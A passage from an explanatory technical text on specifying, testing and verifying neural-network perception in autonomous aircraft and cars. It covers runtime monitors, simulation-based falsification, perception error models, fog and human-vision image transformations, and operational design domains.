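In the last row, the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line and heads right by more than 11.66 degrees. The network may then report the centre instead of the right, or a straight heading instead of a right one, but not both. In the first row, the requirements permit even the worst output because the aircraft can still recover from one wrong command. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that meets all these single-image requirements also meets the assumption over time. Engineers can therefore test the network on labelled images in any order. The project's industry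 partner uses the requirements to help specify the network.

### What the assumption takes for granted

The assumption is small because the model is deterministic. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and each command has exactly one effect, so the outputs so far determine its position and heading. Consistent with this, the assumption has one state for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach, which is 7 of 9 in the coarse model and 301 of 303 in the fine one.

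As a result, a network that ignores the camera can meet the requirement. If its output is always "centre, straight", the controller never turns, and in the model an aircraft that never turns stays on the line. On a real taxiway, a crosswind or a sloping surface would push it off. The proof is correct, but the assumptions W about the world leave out the disturbances that make a camera necessary. Engineers could add them to the model, but the resulting assumption would be stricter and probably larger, and a monitor would have to allow for several possible positions at once.

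To find out how often TaxiNet would break the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured its errors on 11,108 images and entered the frequencies into PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in transition systems. They used PRISM to confirm that the aircraft never leaves its safe states if a monitor stops it at the first forbidden output. They also compared two versions of the network and found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 for both as the run gets longer, but much more slowly for the more accurate one.

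A forbidden sequence with any constant chance of occurring will eventually occur with probability 1, so the important measure is how soon it occurs. The paper's error frequencies imply a stop after about 15 outputs on average. When the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, the network's output makes the controller turn right 29% of the time, usually because the network misclassifies the heading as left. The aircraft is then on the right and heading right, and the next output fails to turn it back in 26% of cases. The coarse grid exaggerates the danger, since a single wrong command moves the aircraft from the middle third of the taxiway to an outer third. A real aircraft would drift more gradually and could correct its course on the way.

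PRISM also draws each error independently of the one before, as the crash-rate calculations did. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, which is a reason to doubt this independence. An aircraft that taxis in the dark has the higher error rate for the whole run, and frequencies averaged over both conditions don't match the error rate in either one.

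### What can be proved of the network

A model checker can prove that the aircraft is safe *if* the network meets the assumption. To complete the argument, engineers would have to prove that the network meets it for every image the camera could produce. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible because the network is too complex and, as with the lane-keeping car, nobody has a precise model of the camera. The table shows what remains possible for each kind of requirement.

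| Requirement | Proof | Test | Monitor in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes in one recorded clip do not remove a pedestrian's box | Yes, frame by frame, if the network is small enough | Yes | No |
| A reported pedestrian stays reported | No | Yes, without labels | Yes |
| Every pedestrian is reported | No | Yes, with labels | No |
| Each output is permitted for the true state | No | Yes, with labels | Only if another sensor measures the true state |
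| Each output sequence meets the output-only assumption | No | Yes, on image sequences | Yes |

A monitor does not need the missing proof because it checks only the sequence that occurs. However, the system must have a safe action to take when the monitor raises an alarm. An aircraft can stop safely on a taxiway, but a car cannot simply stop in the fast lane of a motorway.

The alarm must also come early enough. The output-only assumption forbids a dangerous output before the controller acts on it. Under the pedestrian rule, a monitor can raise an alarm at the first miss, but it needs all five later frames to confirm that a detection was stable. At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, the car covers 7 metres during those five frames.

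## Using simulation to find which perception errors cause accidents

For TaxiNet, a computer could work out every permitted sequence of outputs because even the most detailed model of the aircraft and its controller had only 92,709 states. Nobody has a comparable model of a car in city traffic, but engineers can run the whole car in a simulator, look for crashes, and trace each one back to the perception errors that led to it.

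### Specifying the car instead of the network

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that engineers should formally specify the whole system, or a part of it whose task they can state precisely. They think the learned component may not need a formal specification, and that engineers could instead test it against a "likely specification" inferred from examples of its behaviour.

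Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, give this requirement for an emergency braking system:

G [ AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ ]

G means the same as □, so the car must stay more than a distance Δ from every object for as long as it moves. An engineer can write this requirement without defining a pedestrian in pixels, and a simulator can check it because it stores the position of every object. Misclassifications also differ in importance, so an attack that fools a network shows little until we know how it affects the car.

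The formula is too simple for a real street. With Δ at one metre, it forbids a car from driving slowly past a parked van 80 centimetres away, but permits it to stop suddenly in the fast lane. A traffic engineer can see and correct these mistakes more easily than mistakes in a condition on pixel values.

People who build and buy components also need requirements on the components themselves. A company that sells one detector to three car makers cannot test it with their planners if it has no access to them. A reviewer who watches a simulated crash has to decide whether the detector or the planner must change. Without a requirement on the detector, developers would have to repeat the simulations of the whole car each time they retrain the detector.

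*Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, an NVIDIA paper by Singh, Hari and colleagues, adds that ISO 26262 calls for unit and integration tests as well as system tests. Simulating complete driving scenarios covers only the system tests. The paper also describes current practice, in which experts rely on experience to set conservative accuracy limits that are the same for all conditions, so a car on an empty rural road has to estimate its position as accurately as one at a busy intersection.

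Seshia, Desai and colleagues accept much of this. They write that large systems need modular analysis and that somebody has to connect system requirements with component requirements. But they use the constraints they derive for a network's inputs to decide where to search for failures, and do not regard these constraints as the network specification that a supplier's contract would need.

In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia accept that the perception module may be faulty and use failures found in simulation to work out what the controller can assume about it. In their lane-keeping example, the first attempt failed and the fifth passed.

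### Searching only where perception decides the outcome

*Falsification* is a search for a simulated run that violates a requirement. For a car with a camera, the search has to cover images as well as speeds and distances, and a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid most of this search by first finding out where the images matter. Their example is an emergency braking system with a classifier that reports whether there is a car ahead. The method has five steps:

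1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, simulate many starting speeds and distances, and record which of them are safe.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. This is the *region of uncertainty*.
4. Generate images that match these conditions and look for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
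5. Simulate the complete car with those images. If it does not crash, update the region and search again.

Any crash in step 1 has a cause other than perception. The detector made no mistake in SMIRK's two collisions, so they would have appeared in this step.

For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues placed a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran the classifier on 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results to get a rough map of its failures. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, the map's predictions differed from the network's output in 8.7% of 300 random checks. The map showed that AlexNet tends to recognise a car in either lane and to miss one in the middle of the road.

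Some misses are irrelevant. A second classifier, Inception-v3, failed on an isolated image of a car 4.9 metres away, but the miss had no effect because the simulated vehicle uses radar within 30 metres and the camera only beyond that.

Step 3 can discard dangerous situations, because a classifier that is always wrong is not necessarily the worst one. If an assisted car never reports a pedestrian, an attentive driver brakes. If the car instead reports the pedestrian for half a second, starts to brake and then loses them, the driver may already be relying on the car to brake. Step 3 discards this situation because it is safe both with perfect perception and with a classifier that is always wrong. Engineers can skip step 2 and search every condition that is safe with perfect perception, an option that Dreossi and colleagues mention. This takes longer but keeps such cases in the search.

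### A score for how close a run came to a crash

Breach, the search tool, gives each run a *robustness score* that is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it, much like the quality value in TQTL. For the requirement "the distance to the car ahead is always above zero", the score is the smallest distance during the run. If there are two requirements, the run's score is the lower of the two. Breach then looks for starting conditions that lower the score until it falls below zero. If the smallest distance is 8 metres when the car starts at 60 km/h and 5 metres when it starts at 62 km/h, a faster start is worth trying next.

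The table shows six runs that used an image AlexNet misclassified. Dreossi and colleagues repeated two of these runs with the car ahead moved sideways so that AlexNet would recognise it.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Score, car missed | Score, car recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 40 m | −24.60 | |
| 43 km/h | 45 m | −23.86 | 9.09 |
| 50 km/h | 56 m | −24.38 | 12.41 |
| 39 km/h | 35 m | 7.40 | |
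| 40 km/h | 45 m | 7.67 | |
| 45 km/h | 50 m | 9.93 | |

The first three runs ended in a crash. The simulation continues after the impact, so a score of −24.60 means the car went 24.6 metres too far. The last column shows that the miss caused two of these crashes, since the car stayed at least 9 metres away when the classifier recognised the obstacle. In the other three runs, the same kind of miss did no harm. At 40 km/h, a miss is dangerous at a distance of 40 metres but harmless at 45.

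No score in the table lies between −23 and 7. Six runs are few, but they suggest that this car either brakes in time or hardly brakes at all. If so, the scores give little indication of which way a search for lower scores should move, because starting conditions that almost cause a crash score about as well as those with a wide safety margin.

### Simulating the errors instead of the images

A simulator has the true position of every object, so engineers can leave out the camera and the network and add perception errors directly to the true data. A *perception error model* takes the list of true objects and returns the list that the network would probably have reported, with some objects missing and others in the wrong place. Engineers fit it to the network's errors on labelled recordings. Piazzoni and colleagues proposed this approach in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision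 Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) to find out whether a perception system is good enough for a given planner.

The model has to reproduce how long errors last. For example, a detector might miss a stopped car in 5% of frames, with a tracker that tolerates 13 misses in a row. If the model draws each miss independently, the chance of 14 in a row during a 55-frame approach is about 2 in 10¹⁷. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, with the same 5% on average, the chance is about 6%. A simulation with independent misses would therefore almost never produce the crashes that occur regularly when misses cluster.

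Singh and colleagues derive requirements by inserting errors into scenarios that a standard driver model handles safely. At each time step they add an error to the car's picture of its surroundings, let the planner react, and check whether the car comes within a set distance of any object. They aim to find every sequence of errors for which the car never comes that close.

There are far too many possible sequences of perception errors to try them all. A ten-second scenario with ten steps a second and one other car, whose position takes two coordinates, has 200 error values. If each can take three settings, there are about 10⁹⁵ combinations. Singh and colleagues therefore rule out absurd errors, such as placing a car in the sky, and ignore objects that could not collide with the vehicle. They also suggest using a simple simulator that calculates only motion, which could run 100 to 1,000 times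 faster than a detailed one.

They then condense the safe sequences into a few limits. Two limit the error in the car's estimate of its own position, one along the road and one across it. Three more are distances to the front, rear and side within which perception must locate each object accurately and classify it correctly. Engineers can trace each limit to a simulated run that failed.

However, the condensed limits no longer include how long an error lasts. For the car in the lane, a single estimate could safely be wrong by 2.4 metres, but a lasting error of more than 0.5 metres was unsafe. A limit without a duration has to use the smaller number, or the car may leave its lane.

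### Training the detector on what happens to the car

Engineers can also use the simulated consequences of perception errors in training. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), Corso and colleagues did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to avoid other aircraft. They calculated how much each possible perception error adds to the risk of the whole flight, then penalised risky errors more heavily in training and generated extra images for risky situations. Collision risk fell by 37% compared with a baseline system.

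Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, train a detector on simulated drives using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The detector samples a set of boxes, the controller acts on them, and the simulator CARLA moves the car. The training method scores the drive on four rules: avoid collisions, keep clear of obstacles, do not brake unnecessarily, and make progress. It then raises the probability of boxes that led to low violation scores. It uses only the results from the controller and the simulator, so it needs no formula for either. They report that detectors trained this way led to safer simulated driving than the baseline models.

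The rule against unnecessary braking is useful because the requirements for the crossing case had no limit on false alarms. But training a detector to improve the car's driving does not necessarily make its detections more accurate. If the planner brakes too late, the detector can earn a better score by placing pedestrians closer than they are. Fan and colleagues assume that the controller breaks no rule when its input is correct, so incorrect detections bring no advantage. They also include ordinary detection accuracy in the reward. The assumption would fail with a controller like SMIRK's, under which the car hit two pedestrians despite correct detections. The developers would then have a detector that compensates for one planner's faults and might cause new faults when used with another.

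### Accuracy on recorded images and safety in the loop

Developers usually test a network offline, on recorded images that stay the same whatever the network outputs. Two early studies compared such tests with driving in a simulator, using networks that predict steering from images. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla and colleagues found that two networks with the same prediction error could differ greatly in how well they drove. Choosing better test data and a better error measure made the offline results agree more closely with driving performance. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Haq and colleagues found that offline tests missed many safety violations that appeared in simulated driving, while large offline errors always led to violations.

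Those networks are old, but Dreossi and colleagues found the same kind of gap with a detector. Their network, trained to recognise cows on the road in Udacity's driving simulator, reached 95% accuracy on the validation images. They then varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of misclassified images. The car hit the cow in most of the simulations they ran with these images. A 5% error rate might have done no harm if the errors were scattered over the car's approach, but if they occur at one position of the cow, they continue for as long as it stands there.

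Closed-loop tests can also miss problems, such as SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker, which showed up in the offline test but not in the simulated scenarios. Simulation is good for finding out whether an error matters, but a large labelled test set is better for measuring how often it occurs.

### Metrics that weight errors by their consequences

Simulating every new version of a detector takes time, so several researchers have tried to make the offline score reflect the consequences of perception errors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes a single score between 0 and 1.

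The metric starts with ordinary measures of detection and tracking, then requires better-fitting boxes for nearby objects and lowers the score for late detection. If the detector misses an object that could come too close, the metric estimates the speed of the impact and multiplies the score by 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries, or 0 for a probable death.

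One of their examples is a street scene from KITTI, with the speeds raised so that a collision is possible. The detector finds five of nine objects and reports nothing false, so its precision is 100%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car would probably kill, and the safety score is 0.

The next table compares the safety score with mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure for detectors. The motorway and the rural road are simulated.

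| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: safety | Motorway: mAP | Motorway: safety | Rural: mAP | Rural: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The order changes on the motorway. RRC found only 4% of the objects there, but according to Volk and colleagues these included the ones most relevant to a collision. RRC is still in the lowest of their five classes, "insufficient".

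In the rural scene, RRC found 14% of the objects but scored 0.79, which counts as "very good". The printed formula should give at most 0.57, because it averages one measure that cannot exceed 0.14 when 86% of objects are missed and another that cannot exceed 1. Volk and colleagues explain that one of the two objects in the scene was too far away to matter, so the calculation must leave out irrelevant objects, a step that the formula does not include.

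Two of the severity factors come from dividing the range from 0 to 1 into even steps rather than from injury statistics. The factors apply only to missed objects, so a false alarm counts the same whether it makes the car brake in front of a lorry or is in an empty field. The metric is therefore a poor measure of ghost braking. Volk and colleagues state that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle. The metric seems most useful for choosing between detectors, but it cannot replace a permitted error rate.

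### When the search finds nothing

If 3,000 simulated drives, sampled at random from real driving conditions, all end safely, the crash rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Falsification can't give even this bound, because the tool chooses which drives to simulate and stops when time runs out. Dreossi and colleagues write that we can't expect falsification to prove a system correct. They think proof might be possible if a verifier could handle the two simplified systems and a systematic search could cover the whole region of uncertainty.

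The failures that a search finds depend on the rest of the car. In the braking example, a car whose camera missed the obstacle still detected it by radar at 30 metres, but crashed from 40 km/h. The first pedestrian example used a friction coefficient of 0.7 and a delay of 0.3 seconds. With those values, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 64 km/h, the highest speed in the study. If it kept its speed until the radar took over, it could stop in time from every starting condition beyond 30 metres, and the region of uncertainty there would be empty. The classifier would then need no requirement for this hazard. A software update that makes the brakes respond later could bring the requirement back, so engineers have to repeat the derivation whenever the planner or the brakes change.

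A network that fails on a simulated image may not fail on a similar real one. AlexNet missed a car that Dreossi and colleagues had placed on a picture of a desert road, but it may well recognise a real car in the same position. Overlooking a real weakness in the network is more dangerous, and a simulator that draws clean edges and even light may never produce the images that the network gets wrong on the road. An error model fitted to real recordings avoids artificial images, but it contains only the errors that occurred in those recordings.

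## Turning operating conditions into image changes to test or verify

An operational design domain might include the entry "daylight fog with at least 100 metres of visibility". Before engineers can test or verify a detector against it, they have to work out what such fog does to an image. They can do this in six steps:

1. List the conditions in the ODD.
2. Find out how each one disturbs vision. Fog, for example, lowers contrast.
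3. Choose an image transformation, which is a formula that makes a similar change to a recorded image.
4. Set the transformation's range, from no effect to the worst that the ODD allows.
5. State what the network's output must still satisfy across that range.
6. Test samples from the range, or try to prove the requirement for all of it.

A *semantic perturbation* is a change to an image that corresponds to a change in the world, unlike arbitrary pixel noise.

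### A checklist of visual hazards

For the second step, engineers can use CV-HAZOP, the checklist that Salay and colleagues suggested for finding the conditions in a risk budget. It adapts HAZOP, a method from the process industries. In HAZOP, analysts combine each parameter of a plant, such as the flow in a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and ask what each combination would mean.

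Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the guide words to the path that visual information takes. Light sources send light through a medium to objects, an observer (the camera) turns the light into data, and an algorithm interprets the data. Four simplified entries show the result:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
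| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | A stereo camera cannot match points between its two images |
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is too short | Underexposed areas lose detail |

The medium has a transparency parameter, which describes how much light dims per unit of distance. Applying the guide word "less" to this parameter leads to fog. The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, some with several meanings, and after a year of work the analysts had 947 entries.

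Six experts judged 289 of these entries relevant to stereo vision. KITTI, the street dataset used in several of the derivations above, contained only 76 of them. In the image areas that the experts marked as hazardous, six stereo algorithms had error rates between 1.05 and 2.23 times those for the whole image. This shows that experts using the checklist can recognise difficult areas, but the comparison can't reveal hazards missing from the checklist.

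Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the analysts and that no systematic method exists for adapting the guide words to a new field. By 2018, the CV-HAZOP list had grown by half in three years, to about 1,500 entries according to Murschitz's *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*. Some of the additions may only be finer detail, but the earlier list probably had gaps.

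### Fog with a stated visibility

For fog, physics supplies both the transformation and its range. In the standard attenuation formula, usually credited to the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder, the light that reaches the camera from a point at distance d is

L = t·L₀ + (1 − t)·A

L₀ is the light the camera would receive in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of the original light that gets through. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which t has fallen to 5%, so

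t = 0.05^(d/V)

The fog adds the same amount of light to two points at the same distance, so the difference in their brightness shrinks to t times its original value. The distances in the next table come from the braking example at the start, where a car travelling at 50 km/h had to detect a pedestrian 21 metres away on a dry road and 35 metres away on a wet one.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 21 m | Contrast left at 35 m |
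|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 73% | 59% |
| 100 m | 53% | 35% |
| 50 m | 28% | 12% |

Suppose the ODD allows fog down to 100 metres of visibility. On a scale from 0 to 1, a dark coat has brightness 0.2, the wall just behind it 0.6 and the fog 0.8. In the thickest allowed fog, at 35 metres, the coat appears as 0.59 and the wall as 0.73, so the difference between them falls from 0.40 to 0.14. If the detector must report a pedestrian 35 metres away in clear air, it must still do so for every t between 0.35 and 1, where t is the fraction of the clear-air contrast that remains.

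Engineers can also lower the car's speed. At 50 metres of visibility and 50 km/h, only 12% of the contrast remains at the required detection distance. At 30 km/h on the same wet road, the car needs to detect the pedestrian at only about 14 metres, where 42% remains. Limiting speed in fog may be easier than building a detector that works at 12% contrast.

The formula assumes uniform fog in daylight. It doesn't include the glow that headlights create at night or the water that collects on a lens. It also applies to light intensity, but most cameras store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so engineers have to convert the pixel values to a linear scale before applying the formula and convert them back afterwards. Each pixel needs its own distance, because fog fades a wall 60 metres away more than a person 35 metres away.

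Engineers can't tell how thick fog is from the contrast in an image. A pedestrian at 35 metres in 100-metre visibility loses as much contrast as one at 70 metres in 200-metre visibility, and a grey coat against a grey wall has little contrast even in clear air. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Engineers can state an ODD in system terms, such as weather and position, or in image terms, such as brightness and contrast, and the two boundaries don't always match. A monitor that checks only image contrast may therefore accept images from outside the ODD and reject images from inside it.

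### Ranges based on human vision

Many disturbances, such as frost on a windscreen, have no formula this simple. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments on people to set the range of image changes. It argues that a change that does not affect human recognition should not affect the network's either.

One paper started from a CV-HAZOP list of 1,470 entries and kept 954. It dropped entries about time, the algorithm and the number of cameras, because transforming a single image cannot represent them. Hazards such as a flickering light therefore need separate requirements over image sequences.

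Two software libraries offered 50 image transformations. Of these, 45 matched hazards on the checklist, and 31 of those could vary continuously. Hu and colleagues then kept one transformation per checklist entry, which left eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, and changes to the red, green and blue values. These eight cover less than 1% of the checklist's 954 entries, and none is fog, rain or snow.

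The strength of a transformation is a poor measure of its effect, since brightening a dark image can reveal an object and brightening a bright one can hide it. Hu and colleagues instead measure the visual change Δv between the original image x and the transformed image x′:

- Δv = 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image;
- Δv = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the transformed image is as good as the original. A second measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, determines whether the change is visible.

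About 2,000 participants looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. This gave two thresholds for each transformation, one for each class of requirement:

- *Correctness-preservation*: for changes up to t_c, the network's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images. Testing this requires labels.
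- *Prediction-preservation*: for changes up to t_p, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for the very smallest changes. This needs no labels.

For frost, t_c is 0.84 and t_p is 0.91. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images, both are 0.61.

None of the 13 classifiers tested, including ResNet50, met the requirements with 95% confidence. Those trained on the larger images came close, losing roughly 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, but frost still more than doubled ResNet50's error rate, from 0.43% to 0.93%. The CIFAR-10 classifiers lost 0.8 to 8 points of accuracy.

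The requirement was impossible to meet in at least one case. A network passes only if its measured loss plus 1.645 standard deviations is no more than zero. For ResNet50 with Gaussian noise, the standard deviation was 0.61 points, so the network would have had to score 1.0 point higher on noisy images than on clean ones. It scored 99.5% on clean images, so it would have needed more than 100% on noisy ones. Larger test batches would reduce the standard deviation, but a network that does equally well on both kinds of image would still fail 95% of the time. A requirement that permits a small stated loss would avoid this problem.

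### Whether the human limit is the right limit

A requirement based on human performance can be too lenient, because a car may need to detect things that people cannot see. If the participants no longer recognised a pedestrian at 35 metres in fog, the requirement would not cover that image, but the car would still have to detect the person by some other means or drive more slowly. The requirement can also be too strict, since people tolerated JPEG compression up to a Δv of 0.94 and a car's cameras may not compress images that much.

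Drivers also have more information than the participants did. They watch a scene for seconds, notice that something moves like a person, and expect people near a crossing. Hu and colleagues restricted the viewing time to make the comparison with a network fair, which makes sense for single images. But if the aim is to drive at least as safely as a person, the human limit measured this way is probably too low.

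The thresholds also depend on the number of participants. With more participants, a smaller drop in performance becomes statistically significant, so the same method would tend to give a lower threshold. Hu and colleagues state that the data apply only to one task, one kind of image and one class of transformations. The frost threshold for recognising cars in photographs therefore can't be reused for pedestrians 60 pixels tall.

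Both requirements are also relative. In one of the paper's illustrations, ResNet50 satisfies correctness-preservation because it classifies one image in three correctly both before and after a change in brightness. The requirement is therefore useful only together with an absolute limit on misses.

Still, the human limit gives a reason for the chosen range, which the benchmarks available at the time did not. They used five preselected strengths per transformation, and Hu and colleagues found that these covered more than the human range in some cases and less in others. For disturbances without a physical formula, the human limit is a reasonable minimum, and engineers can extend the range where the braking distance requires it.

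### Dividing the operating conditions

The York group attaches absolute requirements to stated conditions. In the lane-keeping case, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into *partial operational domains* (PODs), each describing one set of conditions. They start with a simple one, such as a sunny highway, and derive the accuracy, recall and other limits for it. They then change one attribute at a time, such as sun to rain, and merge the PODs in a tree until they cover everything in the ODD that affects the network.

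The tree would become too large to manage if it included every attribute. Machine learning engineers, safety experts and domain specialists therefore decide together which attributes matter. For example, Shahbeigi and colleagues keep road surface quality because it affects lane detection, but say ambient temperature may be left out. Excluded attributes stay in the ODD with a tag, so reviewers can see and challenge the decision. If an excluded attribute later turns out to affect the network, the engineers must update the tree and the requirements.

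*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to cameras that are dirty, worn or badly mounted. It takes a published list of 30 factors that degrade a camera and gives each relevant factor a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for lens scratches. *Situation coverage* means accounting for every feasible combination of these states. One resulting requirement repeats the 50-metre rule from the crossing case and adds the POD in which the rule must hold, here a camera with no degradation.

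Their table keeps extreme temperature, although ambient temperature was a likely exclusion in the lane-keeping case. The two choices are compatible because air temperature barely changes how a lane marking looks, but extreme heat can make a sensor noisier. Whether an attribute matters depends on which part of the path from light to data the experts are considering, and a checklist such as CV-HAZOP can help here.

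They exclude factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these do not change the content of an image. This is correct for a requirement on single images. But the tracker in the stopped-car case stopped tracking after nine misses in a row, and a dropped frame has much the same effect as a miss. The requirements on performance over time therefore have to include these factors.

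The number of combinations is manageable only because the grids keep the factors in five separate groups, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. If factors from different groups can occur together, there are about 81 million combinations. Some of these are ordinary, such as a scratched lens (usage) in low light (environment). Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of which PODs to test first to future work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that ODDs are complex enough to need more general structures than trees.

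### Which changes a verifier can cover

Whether engineers can prove a requirement for a whole range depends largely on how many numbers describe the change. For the verifiable cases in this table, the network must also be small enough for the verification tool to handle.

| Change | What describes it | Proof for one recorded image |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | Two numbers | Possible |
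| Even fog, with known distances | Visibility and fog brightness | Possible |
| A fixed blur, mixed in at varying strength | One number | Possible |
| Camera rotation | Three angles | Possible, with bounds on each pixel |
| Camera movement | Position and angles | Possible for flat objects such as road signs |
| Rain or snow | The place, size and shape of every drop or flake | Sampling only, in practice |
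| New clothing | No general formula | Sampling only |

For fog, engineers can add a layer before the network to calculate the foggy image from t. If all the relevant points are at about the same distance and pixel values are proportional to light, each pixel is A + t(x₀ − A), where x₀ is its value in clear air. The combined network has a single input, t, and the verifier checks t from 0.35 to 1. In the example, the coat's brightness changes by 0.39. If every pixel could change independently by that much, the set of images to check would be far too large and would include one in which the coat and wall are the same grey.

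Verification tools increasingly support properties of this kind. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of the competition's query language could not express linear relations between values, but the version released in 2026 handles both these and nonlinear operations. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, accepts networks with trigonometric functions, which occur in formulas for rotation.

Rotation is harder to handle than fog because pixel values do not change in a straight line as the angle changes. As a camera turns towards a stop sign, one pixel may go from black to white to grey. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) divide the range of angles into sections and fit straight lines above and below sampled values of the pixel. They use a limit on how fast the pixel can change to calculate how far its true value might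 lie outside those lines. They then shift the lines by that amount to enclose the pixel's value at every angle, and pass the shifted lines to a verifier.

Durand and colleagues report run times up to 89% shorter and bounds 7% tighter than an earlier method's. They also found that some of the competition's networks were systematically weak against changes of perspective, and that a runway classifier was vulnerable to camera motion. The formula is valid for any scene if the camera only rotates, but if the camera also changes position, the method requires a flat, unobstructed surface, so it suits road signs and runway markings better than pedestrians.

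They consider snow and lens flare further from the original image than any change of viewpoint. A program can draw snow on a photograph, but a test on such images covers only the snowfall it drew. A change of clothing is harder still to produce, since changing the contrast or camera angle cannot turn an office jacket into a construction worker's outfit.

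## Stating which images a requirement covers

Requirements about fog, blur and rotation apply to altered versions of recorded images, whose contents are already known. But a requirement on a pedestrian detector also has to cover images that nobody has recorded, as in "for every image that shows a pedestrian within 30 metres, the network reports one". It is easy to write "the network reports one" as a condition on the output, for instance that at least one box has the class "pedestrian" and a confidence above 0.5, but there is no formula for which images show a pedestrian within 30 metres.

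A colour image of 752 by 480 pixels consists of about 1.08 million numbers. The formula would have to pick out every combination that shows a person, from any side, in any clothes and in any light. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues) points out that most combinations are noise and that nobody can describe which ones are plausible images. Engineers could leave out this condition and let a verifier search all pixel values. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) reports that this always produces counterexamples, but that experts reject them because they look nothing like what a camera records on the road.

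Anyone who could write a formula for which images show a person within 30 metres would already have a detector, because a program could evaluate the formula on each camera image. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same argument about stop signs. The distance limit is also a problem because a single image does not determine how far away a person is. A child 1.2 metres tall at 24 metres appears as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 36 metres, but the requirement covers only the child.

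Researchers have replaced the formula with small neighbourhoods around labelled images, a classifier attached to the network, a simulator, or a second network.

### Neighbourhoods of labelled images

In the usual robustness property, the network must give the same answer throughout a *norm ball* around a labelled image x₀. The ball contains every image x for which

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

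Engineers have to trust the label of x₀ and argue separately that their images represent all the pedestrians in the operational design domain.

That argument is hard to make because the balls are so small. Some tasks in the 2026 verification competition use an ε of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. In the fog example, a coat of brightness 0.2 stood out against a wall of brightness 0.6. If the person in the coat moves one pixel to the side, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by 0.4, which is 102 times ε, so the new image is far outside the ball.

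No useful network can be robust everywhere, which would require it to give the same answer for any two images within ε of each other. Anyone can turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road in steps smaller than ε, so the network would have to give the same answer for both. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also call this form of robustness intractable to verify.

Still, a norm ball requires only an image and a label, and a failure inside it is hard to dispute. If changing pixel values by 1/255 makes the network miss a clearly visible pedestrian, the network has a defect under any definition of "pedestrian".

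### A classifier inside the network

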